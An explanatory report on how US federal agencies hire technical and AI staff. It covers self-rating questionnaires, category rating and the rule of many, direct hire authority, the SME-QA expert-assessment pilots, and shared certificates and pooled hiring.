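# Expert Assessments and Shared Candidate Lists in US Government AI Hiring

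## How the US government fills a technical job

The US government fills a large part of its civilian jobs through the competitive service, in which an agency advertises a job, members of the public apply, and common rules govern how the agency sorts applicants and whom it may choose. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) sets those rules, and each agency does its own hiring under them. The results have been poor for technical jobs. As of 2019, only about half of the postings for technical experts on USAJOBS, the government's job site, led to a hire, according to Federal News Network's *Agencies find higher quality candidates under new Digital Service, OPM hiring pilot*.

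Two reforms try to improve this process. In subject matter expert qualification assessment (SME-QA), government employees who do the work in question review and interview applicants before the agency declares anyone qualified. Pooled hiring lets several agencies hire from one list, built from a single announcement and assessment.

### From position description to first day

A manager who needs a data scientist begins with a position description, a written account of the duties. A personnel specialist then gives the job a series (an occupation code) and a grade (a pay level). A GS-14 data scientist, for example, is in series 1560 and at the second-highest of the fifteen grades on the General Schedule, the main federal pay scale. The series determines which qualifications applicants need. Under OPM's *Qualifications Standard for Data Science Series, 1560*, they need a degree in mathematics,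 statistics, computer science, data science or a related field, or 30 semester hours of such courses plus further education or experience. A gifted programmer with neither does not qualify, even if the manager wants to hire them. Managers therefore have good reason to help choose the series, and OPM invites them to identify the one that would attract the best applicants (*Data Science Series, 1560*, 2021).

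Since late 2025, a committee that includes the deputy agency head and the chief of staff has also had to approve every new or refilled position, ExecutiveGov reported.

The agency then posts the job and its minimum qualifications on USAJOBS. Applicants send a résumé, which OPM now limits to two pages. The Merit Hiring Plan, the administration's hiring policy of May 2025, added four short essay questions on the Constitution, efficiency, executive orders and work ethic (*Merit Hiring Plan FAQs*, 2025). OPM replaced the question about executive orders in September 2026 after a court order, according to *Following court order, OPM replaces "favorite EO" question for jobseekers* (Wagner, 2026).

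In the traditional process, applicants also fill in a self-assessment questionnaire. OPM's *Trust, but Verify* gives a typical item, which asks applicants to rate their software development skills on a scale from "I have no experience" to "I am an expert". A personnel specialist checks the résumés against the announcement, and those who pass count as minimally qualified. Their questionnaire scores then determine how they rank. The specialist applies veterans' preference, the legal advantage that eligible veterans hold over other qualified applicants, and issues a certificate, the list from which the manager may select. The U.S. Digital Service's *How SME-QA is Different* describes this order of steps. The Digital Service, the White House technology unit that developed SME-QA with OPM, became the U.S. DOGE Service in January 2025. The manager usually interviews applicants only after receiving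 the certificate.

After selecting a candidate, the agency still has to make an offer, complete background checks and agree on a start date. Some people drop out along the way, so selections, offers and people who start work have to be counted separately. Time-to-hire was 101 days in fiscal year 2024, against a target of 80, according to OPM's *Chance to Compete Act of 2024* (2026), a report to Congress on the law of that name.

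### The trouble with self-ratings

Before 2010, applicants wrote long essays about their knowledge and skills. The Obama administration's hiring reform ended that, and the self-rating questionnaire became the default. It spread because it costs almost nothing, a computer can score it, and it seldom draws a legal challenge. These advantages matter because the government receives more than 22 million applications a year for 250,000 to 300,000 jobs, according to *Beyond the checkbox* (Madison and Menchaca, 2025), a study for the Niskanen Center, a think tank. The study put the share of federal jobs relying on self-assessment at 90 percent. Proper tests looked expensive by comparison. The study cites anecdotal reports that developing a single new test can take up to 18 months and cost up to $250,000, and elsewhere puts the cost at $500,000 or more.

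According to Madison and Menchaca, however, the form favors applicants who know to call themselves expert on every line and copy the announcement's keywords into their résumés, while skilled people who do not know these unwritten rules are likely to be eliminated at the first step. The least skilled also tend to overrate themselves, and men do so more than women. The personnel specialist's review corrects little of this, because a specialist can see that a résumé mentions machine learning but often cannot tell whether the applicant has built anything with it. The manager could tell, but typically has no part in the review.

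In *Guidance on the Use of Self-Reported Assessments* (2026), OPM accepts the main criticism of questionnaires, that they cannot distinguish a top performer from an average one. Since September 30, 2025, agencies have been allowed to use them only to check minimum qualifications and eligibility, except for seasonal work, the four lowest grades and cases where OPM grants a waiver. Practice has lagged behind the rule. OPM reported that in the second quarter of fiscal year 2026, which ended six months after the restriction began, 34.3 percent of competitive announcements open to the public included a technical or off-the-shelf assessment. Its target for the year was 75 percent of positions.

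### An invented vacancy

Suppose an agency wants to hire one GS-14 data scientist and ranks applicants the old way, by their scores on a questionnaire. Six people apply, all with the required degree. The table shows each applicant's questionnaire score and the score they would earn on a good work test, which the agency does not give. The pass mark on the test would be 70.

| Applicant | Veterans' preference | Questionnaire score | Work test score |
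|---|---|---|---|
| Abbott | Yes (5 points) | 100 | 52 |
| Boyd | Yes (5 points) | 98 | 60 |
| Cruz | No | 97 | 58 |
| Doyle | No | 95 | 92 |
| Ellis | No | 84 | 98 |
| Ford | Yes (5 points) | 78 | 91 |

The agency puts everyone who scores 90 or more on the questionnaire into its top group, so the certificate lists Abbott, Boyd, Cruz and Doyle, with the two veterans first. The manager interviews all four and finds that only Doyle can do the work. But Doyle has no veterans' preference, and a manager may not choose a non-veteran over a veteran in the same group without an approved "pass-over".

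The agency has grounds for a pass-over here. Agencies may seek one when a veteran lacks the qualifications to do the job, as OPM explains in its final rule on ranking, *Reinvigorating Merit-Based Hiring Through Candidate Ranking in the Competitive and Excepted Service* (2025). But the agency must then argue, twice, that someone it has just certified as qualified should never have been on the list. Many managers would rather return the certificate unused and start again.

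This process also hurts veterans. Ford would have been a strong hire but gave modest answers and never reached the manager. Veterans' preference is supposed to favor veterans among people who can do the job, but in this case being "qualified" meant little more than having a degree and rating oneself highly.

### Category rating and the rule of many

The agency in the example used category rating. Under this method, an agency defines two or more quality groups in advance, places each qualified applicant in one, and lists veterans ahead of non-veterans within each group instead of adding preference points to their scores. The manager selects only from the highest group, though the agency may merge the top two groups if the highest has fewer than three people. Veterans with a compensable service-connected disability of 10 percent or more go into the highest group regardless of score, except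 in scientific and professional jobs at GS-9 and above. OPM's standard for data science treats the series as professional and scientific, so the exception should apply to a GS-14 data scientist.

Category rating became the norm in 2010, when a presidential memorandum required it in place of the "rule of three", under which managers chose among the three highest-scoring candidates. Congress abolished the rule of three in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019, but OPM did not issue the final rule for its replacement, the "rule of many", until September 2025. The final rule took effect on November 7, 2025, and agencies had until March 9, 2026 to comply. Agencies may use either category rating or the rule of many, but not both in the same hiring action. OPM's *Rule of Many Overview* (2025), a set of training slides, describes category rating as still permitted but "not the preferred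 method".

Under the rule of many each applicant receives a score out of 100, and those who pass receive 5 or 10 extra points if they hold the relevant preference. The agency lists them in score order, with veterans ahead of non-veterans who have the same score, and sends the top part of the list to the manager. Disabled veterans again go first, with the same exception for scientific and professional jobs. Before advertising, the agency has to choose and announce one of four ways to decide how long the list will be:

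- a cut-off score that rests on an analysis of the job;
- a cut-off score that rests on business necessity, for instance to keep the number of costly interviews manageable;
- a set number of names, such as the top ten;
- a set percentage of the highest-ranked applicants.

If the cut-off is a set number or percentage of candidates, everyone tied with the last person also goes on the certificate. The aim in every case is to list at least three candidates for each vacancy. The manager may choose anyone on the certificate, but may not choose a non-veteran over a higher-placed veteran without a pass-over.

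Category rating and the rule of many can give a manager different choices from the same scores. If the invented agency had held its work test, Abbott, Boyd and Cruz would have failed. Category rating would have put Ford, Doyle and Ellis in the top group, and the manager could have freely selected only Ford, the one veteran. The rule of many would have ranked Ellis at 98, Ford at 96 with the extra points, and Doyle at 92, and the manager could have selected either Ellis or Ford. In OPM's own example, which has nine applicants, the manager cannot select a non-veteran with a perfect score under category rating while veterans remain in the group, but can select that person first under the rule of many.

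The rule of many does not help, however, if the agency uses the questionnaire scores. Abbott would have 105 points and Boyd 103, both ahead of Doyle's 95, and the manager would have the same problem as before. Ranking treats a person with 97 points as better qualified than one with 96, which makes sense only if the test can measure such a small difference. OPM recognizes that agencies may have to build better assessments, and it assumes that each will take at least 100 hours of staff time, or about $15,500 at OPM's own labor rate. That is a small fraction of the sums in the Niskanen study, and it seems low for a specialized technical test.

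When an agency hires in bulk under the rule of many, a manager may also drop people who have already received three genuine considerations for the same position, starting with the fourth selection. Veterans can be dropped this way without a pass-over. The manager must document the specific skill or attribute each person lacks, and the human resources director must approve. The number dropped may not exceed the number of jobs still open, so an agency filling ten positions can drop at most seven people. The provision does not apply to category rating or to certificates that agencies share.

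### Direct hire authority

OPM expects the rule of many to reduce demand for direct hire authority. OPM's *Direct Hire Authority* explains that this authority lets an agency hire any qualified applicant without rating, ranking or veterans' preference. The agency must still advertise the job, follow the priority rules for displaced federal employees and confirm that the person meets the qualifications, and the new employee normally serves a year's probation. OPM can grant the authority where it finds a severe shortage of candidates or a critical hiring need, either at an agency's documented request or on its own initiative. Government-wide authorities already cover data scientists from GS-11 to GS-15 and, since December 2023, a range of AI jobs.

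The manager in the invented case could have hired Doyle immediately. But when the government hires this way, it gives up the advantage that Congress gave veterans by law. OPM tells agencies to select veterans "as they are found", like anyone else. The government also gives up the ordered comparison of candidates, and with it some assurance that it hired the best applicant.

Direct hire also does not help the manager identify the good applicants. If the personnel specialist's résumé check was the only screen, all six applicants could have reached the manager in no particular order, and a popular posting may draw hundreds. Agencies using direct hire can still skip ranking, but OPM's *Guidance on Use of Hiring Assessments when Utilizing Direct Hire Authority* (2026) now calls for at least one skills-based assessment before a name goes to the manager, while acknowledging that the assessment requirements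 in the Chance to Compete Act apply to ordinary competitive examining.

### Where the two reforms fit

SME-QA keeps the competitive rules but changes how applicants are assessed before those rules apply. In the invented case, data scientists already in government would have read the six résumés and interviewed the plausible applicants. If they judged well, Abbott, Boyd and Cruz would have failed, and the agency would have applied preference only to the three who could do the work. Stephanie Grosser of the Digital Service said in 2019 that the bar for qualification should be the same for everyone and that preference should come afterwards. She added that people in government tend to assume this is illegal.

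Pooled hiring reduces waste at the end of the hiring process by letting agencies that advertise together each hire from the same list. The agency had one vacancy and three people able to fill it, so two good candidates would have had to start over somewhere else. Grosser gave the example of an agency that hires one person from a list of 20 qualified people, leaving the other 19 to start again.

Expert assessments and shared candidate lists are separate practices, and an agency can adopt either without the other. People easily confuse them because they suit the same circumstances. Experts' time is expensive, and U.S. Digital Service's *Subject Matter Expert Qualification Assessments* recommends the method for specialized positions with multiple vacancies for the same role, which a group of agencies is more likely to have than a single office. In the first pilots, however, the Department of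 Health and Human Services and the National Park Service each used experts to fill their own IT vacancies. Agencies could also share a list based on a commercial coding test, of the kind OPM uses in Tech Force, its recruitment of technologists for two-year federal jobs. Before the 2025 ban, they could also have shared a list ranked by self-ratings, and Abbott and Boyd would then have blocked Doyle at every agency sharing it.

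## Running an expert assessment: steps, results and costs

To run an SME-QA round, an agency needs a human resources (HR) specialist, a hiring manager and eight to ten experts who can each spare about a week and a half of working time. The U.S. Digital Service recommends the method for technical jobs at GS-12 and above. In the first pilots, the experts were employees at GS-13 to GS-15 who did the job in question or managed people who did. According to the U.S. Digital Service's case study of those pilots, *SME-QA Hiring Pilot* (2019), none of these experts would later choose from the certificate.

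### The five steps

An expert assessment begins with a job analysis workshop. The U.S. Digital Service's *Job analysis workshop* allots 16 hours for it over two and a half to three days. The experts list the tasks a new employee would do from the first day, group them into competencies and decide how proficient an applicant must be in each. They also write the interview questions and debate two to four sample résumés of moderate strength. The HR specialist documents all this for the case file, because the competencies must be based on real job tasks to withstand a legal challenge.

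The organizer has to decide at this stage whether to hire for one role or several. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) advertised four varieties of IT specialist at once and let applicants choose two. HR staff had to track by hand which roles each applicant had chosen. HHS had allowed only nine hours for the workshop, and Digital Service staff spent three weeks afterwards asking the experts for the missing criteria. The case study recommends a separate announcement for any role whose applicants cannot be assessed on the shared competencies.

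Next, the HR specialist writes a short announcement from the workshop's results instead of pasting in the position description. The announcement lists the competencies as the qualifications and explains each round of assessment. In the pilots, the experts chose how many résumé pages they would read, two at HHS and three at Interior. They said afterwards that this was enough. A government-wide two-page limit has since removed most of that choice.

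The U.S. Digital Service's *Creating a SME-QA job announcement* describes two ways to cap applications, each with a drawback. An agency can accept only the first 100 applicants, for example, which limits the experts' workload but may close the posting within hours. Or it can close the posting at midnight on the day the hundredth application arrives, which gives people with day jobs a chance to apply but may bring in far more than 100 applications.

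In the third step, the HR specialist removes only applicants who sent no résumé or fail the citizenship requirement. Two experts then read each remaining résumé independently, and a third breaks ties. The experts write one to three sentences justifying each decision. The HR specialist checks that they named a competency the applicant lacked for every rejection, but does not question their judgment.

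Experts do not always agree. At HHS, 27 percent of résumés needed a third reader, compared with 20 percent at Interior, where the experts had an extra hour of training and no "borderline" rating. The Digital Service also tested whether HR specialists could apply the experts' criteria by having two of them review all 388 résumés from the pilots. The specialists' results differed from the experts' and varied widely from each other. This is some of the better evidence for using experts, though the case study gives no rate of disagreement to compare with the experts' own.

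Applicants who pass the résumé review have a phone interview with an expert, which tests the breadth of their knowledge. Those who pass have a second phone interview with a different expert, which tests depth. The U.S. Digital Service's *Interviewing Applicants* tells interviewers to type up the answers, rate each one and return the form by the end of the next business day. HR then combines the ratings into a score. The U.S. Digital Service's *Understanding the SME-QA Process* explains that applicants need 70 points to count as qualified and cannot reach that score before this stage.

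Two successive interviews with one expert each take less of the experts' time than one interview with two experts, because only applicants who pass the first interview get a second. In the Digital Service's example, 67 first interviews and 38 second ones use 105 hours of experts' interviewing time, while 67 joint interviews would use 134. Organizers can save more time by leaving HR staff out of the calls. HHS had an HR staff member listen to every interview as a legal precaution, which took 145 hours. Interior's HR staff read the transcripts instead.

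Finally, the HR specialist applies veterans' preference only to applicants who passed, sorts them into categories and issues the certificate. The manager can select directly from the transcripts or hold further interviews, according to the U.S. Digital Service's *Issuing a Certificate*. Managers at both pilot agencies chose to interview again. An agency that uses the rule of many will need numerical scores at this point, as OPM notes, so it should decide on a scoring method in the workshop.

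### The 2019 pilots

The U.S. Digital Service and OPM ran the first two pilots in spring 2019. HHS wanted up to ten GS-13 IT specialists in one location, and the National Park Service, part of the Interior Department, wanted up to seven system administrators at the same grade in three locations. The baseline was the average of the five most recent comparable hiring actions for HHS and a single action from the year before for Interior. The counts of qualified and selected candidates come from the Digital Service's *SME-QA Hiring Pilot Final Report* (2019).

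| | HHS | Interior |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 164 | 224 |
| Passed résumé review | 103 | 78 |
| Passed first interview | 54 | 38 |
| Qualified | 36 | 25 |
| Selected | 7 | 13 |
| **Selected as share of qualified** | **19%** | **52%** |
| Baseline: qualified | 124 | 73 |
| Baseline: selected | 3 | 0 |
| **Baseline: selected as share of qualified** | **2%** | **0%** |

The rates overstate the improvement because SME-QA reduces the number of qualified candidates, which is the denominator. If HHS had still selected only three people, its rate would have risen from 2 to 8 percent. The number of selections is a better measure, and it rose at both agencies. But it also depends on how many jobs an agency has to fill, and the report does not give the number of vacancies for the baselines. Interior passed its target partly because it shared the certificate with other offices. HHS selected only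 seven people for its ten openings, although its experts had found 36 qualified.

The way agencies were selected is also a problem. The Digital Service looked for agencies that had received certificates with no qualified candidates, then compared the pilots with those agencies' earlier hiring. Some improvement was likely anyway, because an unusually bad round tends to be followed by a better one. The agencies also had to commit experts and at least five vacancies, so they were keen to hire. Digital Service staff managed both projects, ran the training, kept the schedule and then wrote the evaluation. The pilots therefore show what a motivated agency can do with outside help, but not what an average HR office would achieve alone.

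Managers made their first selections 11 to 16 days after receiving the certificate, compared with a government-wide average of 37 days. Getting from the job posting to the certificate took 3.5 months at HHS and 2.5 months at Interior, which saved time by booking each second interview as soon as an applicant had passed the first. In later pilots, this stage took two agencies about 5.5 weeks with a purpose-built tool for reviewing résumés and a written test in place of the first interview, according to the U.S. Digital Service's *Results*.

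The final report puts the break-even point at six selections, where the cost per hire would equal the industry average. The cost table in the U.S. Digital Service's *Round One Pilots* does not quite support this. The table assumes 690 hours of work, with eight experts at 57.5 hours each and two HR specialists at 115 hours each, and its costs per hire imply a total of about $33,460. Six hires would then cost about $5,577 each, above the industry benchmark of $4,425, and an agency would need to make eight hires to get below it. Four hires would be enough to get below the table's benchmark of $10,561 for external hires at federal agencies. These figures include the time of experts and HR specialists but not that of the Digital Service's project managers.

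Veterans made up four of the 36 qualified applicants at HHS and five of the 25 at Interior. Many other veterans failed the assessments. The Digital Service argues that those who passed had a better chance of selection than usual, since managers had no reason to avoid them. That is plausible, but nine people are too few to show whether veterans gain overall. The change made some HR staff uncomfortable. One specialist wanted to re-examine every veteran the experts had rejected, until OPM confirmed that the documented reasons were sufficient.

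At HHS, private-sector applicants did about as well as federal employees and contractors, but at Interior they did worse. The page limit was supposed to help private-sector applicants, since federal résumés tend to be much longer. Résumé length made little difference, except that applicants with one page or more than ten did worse on average.

### Later totals and the federal dashboard

The Digital Service's *Results* page counts 17 completed actions involving 42 agencies, with entries running into 2022. No newer cumulative count appears to exist.

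| Stage | Number | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 6,450 | – |
| Qualified | 933 | 14% |
| Selected | 406 | 44% |
| Accepted an offer | 274 | 67% |

About 4 percent of applicants accepted an offer. Results varied widely, and three of the 17 hiring actions produced more than half of the accepted offers. Managers selected enough people to fill the advertised vacancies in 13 actions, but enough people accepted offers in only eight. The Environmental Protection Agency had four openings for IT specialists, but only two of its 102 applicants passed. Experts at the General Services Administration (GSA) qualified 203 people for 50 contract specialist jobs, but managers selected only 30.

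A public dashboard that OPM, GSA, the Digital Service and other agencies released in January 2021 allows a wider comparison. In fiscal year 2020, agencies relied on self-assessment and a résumé check for 90 percent of competitive announcements open to the public, and 53 percent of those led to a selection. Federal News Network's *Agencies struggle to find qualified talent through public job postings* reported that every SME-QA announcement led to a selection.

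This comparison is weaker than it looks because there were very few SME-QA actions and most advertised several jobs, while an announcement counts as a success if it leads to even one selection. If each vacancy had a 53 percent chance of ending in a selection and the outcomes were independent, an announcement for five vacancies would produce at least one selection about 98 percent of the time, even with no improvement in assessment. The outcomes are not independent, since the jobs share one list of candidates, but advertising several jobs together could by itself explain a large part of the gap.

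Simply adding an assessment did not help either. Nextgov's *Dashboard Offers Data on Agency Hiring Processes and Lack of Objective Assessments* (2021) reports that announcements with at least one additional assessment also led to a selection 53 percent of the time. GSA used additional assessments in 72 percent of its postings, more than any other agency, but made a selection from only 34 percent of its postings. Nextgov's *Can better data improve federal hiring?* (2021) notes that one other combination, self-ratings with OPM's automated USA Hire tests and a further assessment, also led to a selection 100 percent of the time.

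The results for fiscal year 2025 were similar. OPM's *Chance to Compete Act of 2024 Consolidated Report to Congress* (2025) reports that 91 percent of open competitive announcements still relied on self-reports alone. These averaged 1.07 selections per announcement, compared with 0.91 for announcements with other assessments. Because the figures combine all kinds of assessments and jobs, they provide little evidence about SME-QA itself.

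None of these figures measure whether the people hired through SME-QA do the job better, which is what matters most. As of July 2026, OPM was still developing a measure of the quality of hires, according to its *Chance to Compete Act of 2024 Governmentwide Implementation Plan* (2026).

### Too many applicants for too few experts

Both 2019 announcements used the midnight rule with a limit of 100 applications and closed within two days. The final report estimates that more than 100 to 200 applications would overwhelm a group of eight to ten experts. It admits that the process therefore favors people who apply fastest or hear of the job in advance over the most qualified.

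I think this is SME-QA's most serious defect, since its whole justification is that it picks people on merit. A careful assessment of the first 200 people cannot find the best candidate if that person sees the posting on the third day. The pilot agencies made things worse by recruiting only through a mass email to internal employees. The Digital Service tried to widen the field through Twitter and online forums, but Interior's experts still placed only one of their 25 qualified applicants in the top category. Raising the cap does not necessarily keep a posting open longer. FedScoop's *USDS pilot to hire data scientists at 10 agencies* reported that a later joint announcement for data scientists reached its limit of 500 in under 48 hours.

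Interviews take up much of the experts' time. The Digital Service first allowed an hour and a half for each, including preparation and paperwork, and later raised this to two hours. At that rate the 105 interviews in its example would take 210 hours. It proposed several ways to cope:

- recruit more experts, if necessary by combining offices or agencies that need the same role;
- cut the first interview to 30 minutes, or replace it with a written assessment;
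- appoint a project manager outside HR, and automate the scheduling and résumé review;
- publicize the job before it opens, so that good candidates are ready to apply.

Better tools speed up résumé review. It took 19 and 12 days in the first two pilots, when OPM's hiring software logged experts out after 15 idle minutes and lost their unsaved notes. With the purpose-built tool it took less than a week, according to the U.S. Digital Service's *Preparing for Resume Reviews*. The same guide describes a variant for agencies with one to three openings. Experts rate each résumé as not meeting, meeting or exceeding the requirements, and interview only applicants who exceed them, plus disabled veterans who meet them. This avoids many interviews but relies more on the résumé, which the interviews were meant to check.

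In 2019, the Digital Service decided against using software to screen résumés after Amazon and Google said they had tried this and given up, partly because the algorithms reinforced existing bias. It also rejected long tests, which it expected to drive away applicants with other options. Experts seem willing to assess applicants. The Digital Service said in GovLoop's *USDS, OPM Test New Ideas for Improving Hiring Outcomes* that all of them would do it again, though their home offices may be less willing to spare them.

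### The rules since 2024

OPM's director told agencies in September 2019 that experts could assess applicants before HR declared them qualified, according to the U.S. Digital Service's *Changing how the government hires technical talent*. The Chance to Compete Act of 2024 put this into law. A subject matter expert may now develop an assessment with HR staff and use it to decide who passes or to rank applicants for category rating. The law also allows the selecting official to serve as an expert, which the pilots avoided. That should help small offices, but it removes a check on managers who already have a favorite.

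From December 23, 2027, agencies must use a technical assessment for competitive hiring. The law defines a technical assessment as a position-specific tool that is based on a job analysis and does not rely mainly on self-ratings. Until that date, agencies must prefer such assessments where practicable and explain in the job posting if they use something else. After it, an agency head can exempt a job series for three years by certifying to OPM and Congress that a technical assessment is impracticable. OPM's implementation plan aims for full coverage by the end of fiscal year 2028, nine months after the legal deadline.

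Agencies do not have to use SME-QA. Under OPM's February 2026 guidance on self-reported assessments, they can use structured interviews and expert résumé reviews, but also work samples, skills tests and USA Hire. In March 2026 OPM extended USA Hire's standard tests from 138 job series to 412. These tests measure general abilities such as reasoning and reading, and an agency can buy them without taking experts away from their work. OPM treats them as meeting the requirement for a "position-specific" assessment, though it is debatable whether a general test does. An agency short of time will probably choose the standard tests, and may then send managers a list of candidates who have strong general abilities but cannot do the particular job.

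Agencies that want to use experts have more support than they did in 2019. OPM had trained 53 "master trainers" in SME-QA by September 2025, and its hiring software now has a function for structured résumé review. The February guidance also lets an agency include in the application up to three short questions about technical ability, with answers of at most 700 characters each. Experts could use the answers to screen out weak applicants before interviews.

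Under direct hire authority, an agency can use the same interviews but not the ranking. In an example from OPM's *Merit Hiring Plan Learning Series: Direct Hire Authority & Assessments* (2026), an expert or the hiring manager interviews applicants for a GS-13 program manager position, and everyone who scores at least 90 goes on the certificate in random order. The agency must set the passing score in advance and cannot trim the list to the best ten. The manager gets a long unsorted list if the passing score is too low and may get an empty certificate if it is too high.

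## Sharing one candidate list among agencies

An expert assessment takes about the same staff time whether the agency hires one person or ten, so agencies can save time by sharing the resulting list in one of two ways. With a shared certificate, an agency finishes hiring from its own list and then passes the remaining names to others. In pooled hiring, OPM or a lead agency plans one announcement for many agencies from the start. The two methods have different rules on who chooses first and how long the list lasts.

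### Passing on a certificate

The Competitive Service Act of 2015, which became law in March 2016, lets one agency hire from another's competitive certificate. *Implementing Policy Guidance for the Competitive Service Act (Shared Certificates)* (McGettigan, 2018), a memo that OPM revised in December 2025, requires the receiving agency's job to match the original in series, grade, duty location and full performance level (the highest grade the employee can reach without competing again). The receiving agency must also make its selection within 240 days of the date on the original certificate. OPM allows no extensions, according to its *USA Staffing Shared Certificate Guide* (2026).

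Suppose the agency in the invented vacancy had held its work test and hired Ellis, leaving Ford and Doyle. Another agency could then hire either of them as a GS-14 data scientist in the same city, but not in a different city or at GS-13.

The original agency can share its certificate only if it prepares for sharing before it advertises. It must open the announcement under delegated examining authority, which is the power OPM gives agencies to run open competitions, and the jobs must be permanent or for a fixed term. It must also tell applicants that other agencies may use the list and ask whether they agree to share their details. Before sharing the certificate, the agency must finish its own selections and audit the certificate, which uses up part of the 240 days. People who declined its offer can still go on the shared list.

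Agencies advertise these lists to each other through Talent Pools, a feature of the USAJOBS Agency Talent Portal. OPM opened the feature in March 2023 for certificates shared under the Act and added its own pools that September, as Government Executive's *OPM unveils its latest tool to accelerate the federal hiring process* reported. Agencies choose whether to post their lists.

To use a list, the receiving agency needs a shared certificate coordinator, who is an HR specialist certified in delegated examining and trained on the portal. The coordinator copies the list and emails everyone on it to ask if they are still interested. The default deadline for answering is three calendar days, and the portal marks candidates who miss it as having failed to respond. If nobody expresses interest, the coordinator cannot show the list to managers. Applicants who agree to share their details may therefore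 need to watch their email for months after the original agency has finished hiring.

Before it selects anyone, the receiving agency must announce the vacancy to its own employees, give them up to ten days to apply, and review the applicants' qualifications. It must also verify through a job analysis that the original agency's criteria suit its own job. Each agency keeps a complete case file. Even an agency that finds nobody suitable has to open a request in the hiring software, upload the documents, and cancel the request.

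An interim final rule may have changed these conditions. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026), the rule took effect on October 15, 2026, a month before the comment period closed. It lets agencies share certificates and applicant pools for jobs that are common across government. PolicyRisk's *Federal Hiring Moves Beyond the Familiar Top Three Candidates* (2026) says the rule also covers the excepted service, the federal jobs outside the ordinary competitive rules. OPM's January 2026 guide predates the rule, so HR offices should check the guide's location and 240-day limits against the rule before relying on them.

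### Recruiting for many agencies from the start

Agencies choose from OPM's own pools through the same portal. OPM's *Navigating the Cross-Government Hiring Process* gives managers up to 12 months to choose, starting from the date of the certificate. Unlike with a shared certificate, no agency has already picked its preferred candidates. The table compares OPM's pools with shared certificates, using OPM's guidance from before the October rule.

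| | Shared certificate | OPM-run pool |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the assessment | The agency that had the first vacancy | OPM |
| When other agencies may choose | After that agency has finished | Once OPM has issued the list |
| Time limit | 240 days | 12 months |
| What must match | Series, grade, full performance level, location | Series, grade, appointment type, location |
| Notice to the agency's own employees | Required, up to ten days | Not among OPM's steps for managers |

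The longer limit gives managers time to obtain funding and a position description, which may take months. But some candidates will have waited most of a year before anyone calls them, and many of the best will have taken other jobs.

### The GS-14 data scientist pool

During the AI Talent Surge, the recruitment drive that began in October 2023, OPM recruited GS-14 data scientists for the whole government under direct hire authority. OPM's *Cross-Government Hiring* sets out what an agency had to do to hire one:

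1. Find or write a position description for a GS-14 job in series 1560. The agency could see the certificate before it had classified the job, but had to finish classifying it by the time it made a selection. OPM offered samples to copy.
2. Request the list through the Agency Talent Portal, which required a trained shared certificate coordinator.
3. Send OPM a request form naming the HR contacts and hiring managers. Only agencies with a funded vacancy could see the candidates.
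4. Complete a verification form, on which a manager or expert certified that the job required the experience OPM had screened for.
5. Review the certificate in OPM's hiring software and return it with any selections marked.
6. Wait for OPM to check the position description and confirm that the candidate had not withdrawn.
7. Make a tentative offer, bring the person on board through the agency's usual process and tell OPM whether they accepted.

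The verification form covered three kinds of experience: writing code that uses or builds machine learning models, analyzing data with a variety of tools, and working with colleagues to define what a project needs. The agency had to certify that each was important and that a new employee would need it on arrival. An office hiring a statistician to evaluate benefit programs without machine learning could not use the list, even if the job had the right series and grade.

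OPM assessed applicants through a questionnaire, a transcript check and a structured résumé review by subject matter experts. This was less than full SME-QA because no expert interviewed the applicants. A transcript confirms a degree, and an expert can tell whether a résumé describes relevant work, but the hiring manager still had to find out whether the applicant did that work well. Because OPM used direct hire authority, the manager also had no ranking to show whom to interview first.

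OPM tentatively planned to issue the certificates in April 2024. After President Trump froze federal hiring in January 2025, OPM added a page to the request form. An HR official had to confirm that the vacancy fell under an exemption for immigration enforcement, national security, public safety, or the delivery of Social Security, Medicare or veterans' benefits. Any other vacancy needed a written exemption from OPM's acting director. If OPM kept to that schedule and the list stayed valid for the usual 12 months, the freeze covered roughly the last three. Under OPM's January 2026 guide, coordinators still had to complete a hiring freeze form before they could copy a shared list.

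The instructions for the pool don't include the number of hires. OPM required agencies to report whether each candidate accepted, so it should have the figure. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether the list was worth the effort.

### The 2020 data science pilot and two larger programs

An earlier pool for data scientists had used the full expert assessment. The Digital Service, OPM and the Chief Data Officers Council, a group of agencies' heads of data, began the project in August 2020. Federal News Network reported that a single application covered 50 positions at ten agencies. Twenty-three data scientists from eleven agencies assessed the 513 applicants, according to USDS's *Government-wide hiring*. Ten separate rounds with eight experts each would have required 80 experts.

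The announcement used series 0343, for management and program analysts, because OPM did not create the data science series until late 2021. The organizers learned that people used "data scientist" to mean different things. Some data scientists specialized in finding causes and others in machine learning, and some of the work belonged to data analysts or to engineers who build data systems. Ten agencies sharing one list have to account for these differences, which they may not notice until the interviews because the job title is the same.

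On its page about the pilot, USDS does not say how many people were hired, but it notes that the Council published results in June 2021. At the average rates for SME-QA actions, 513 applicants would produce about 72 qualified people and 22 accepted offers, well short of 50. The actual number of hires may be higher because more agencies joined later and the list stayed open until spring 2022.

The largest known total is from a single department, HHS, which made 11,922 hires from shared certificates in 2020–23. Its offices share a secretary and department policies, which removes much of the difficulty of sharing between agencies. HHS also shares more kinds of list than the Competitive Service Act covers. According to HHS (2020), its program replaced earlier agreements under which the National Institutes of Health and other offices exchanged direct-hire and merit staffing certificates. Merit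 staffing mainly serves people who already work for the government, so the total may include many who only changed jobs. The total shows that offices with the same employer will use each other's lists on a large scale, but it is little evidence of whether separate departments will.

The infrastructure hiring drive under President Biden is a closer comparison because OPM worked with seven agencies. Together they hired roughly 5,000 people, according to *Successful Pooled Hiring Starts With Diving the Deep End*, a 2026 essay from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research organization. The Department of Agriculture filled 39 HR jobs from one certificate. However, the 5,000 figure covers the whole drive, and the essay does not separate hires made through pools from the rest.

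### Why agencies leave good lists unused

The FAS essay also gives the fullest account of how pooled hiring goes wrong. Its author supports pooled hiring and worked on these programs at the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. In the author's experience, pools did well when senior officials gave them constant attention, but otherwise failed in much the same ways each time.

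| Problem | How to recognize it | Remedy FAS proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies distrust screening they did not run | They assess people on the certificate a second or third time | Have experts from the participating agencies help design the assessment |
| Demand shifts after recruitment | Agencies that signed up hire slowly or not at all, and the certificate expires | Admit only agencies with funded, named positions, and make those that do not hire explain why publicly |
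| Managers never hear of the list | An agency advertises a job that a current list already covers | Make the hiring software show matching lists before anyone drafts a new announcement |
| Interviews and offers stay separate | Each agency interviews the same people on its own timetable | Hold joint interview days and let managers make offers within 48 hours |
| Managers need permission to look | Requests wait for accounts, passwords and coordinators | Give managers direct access |

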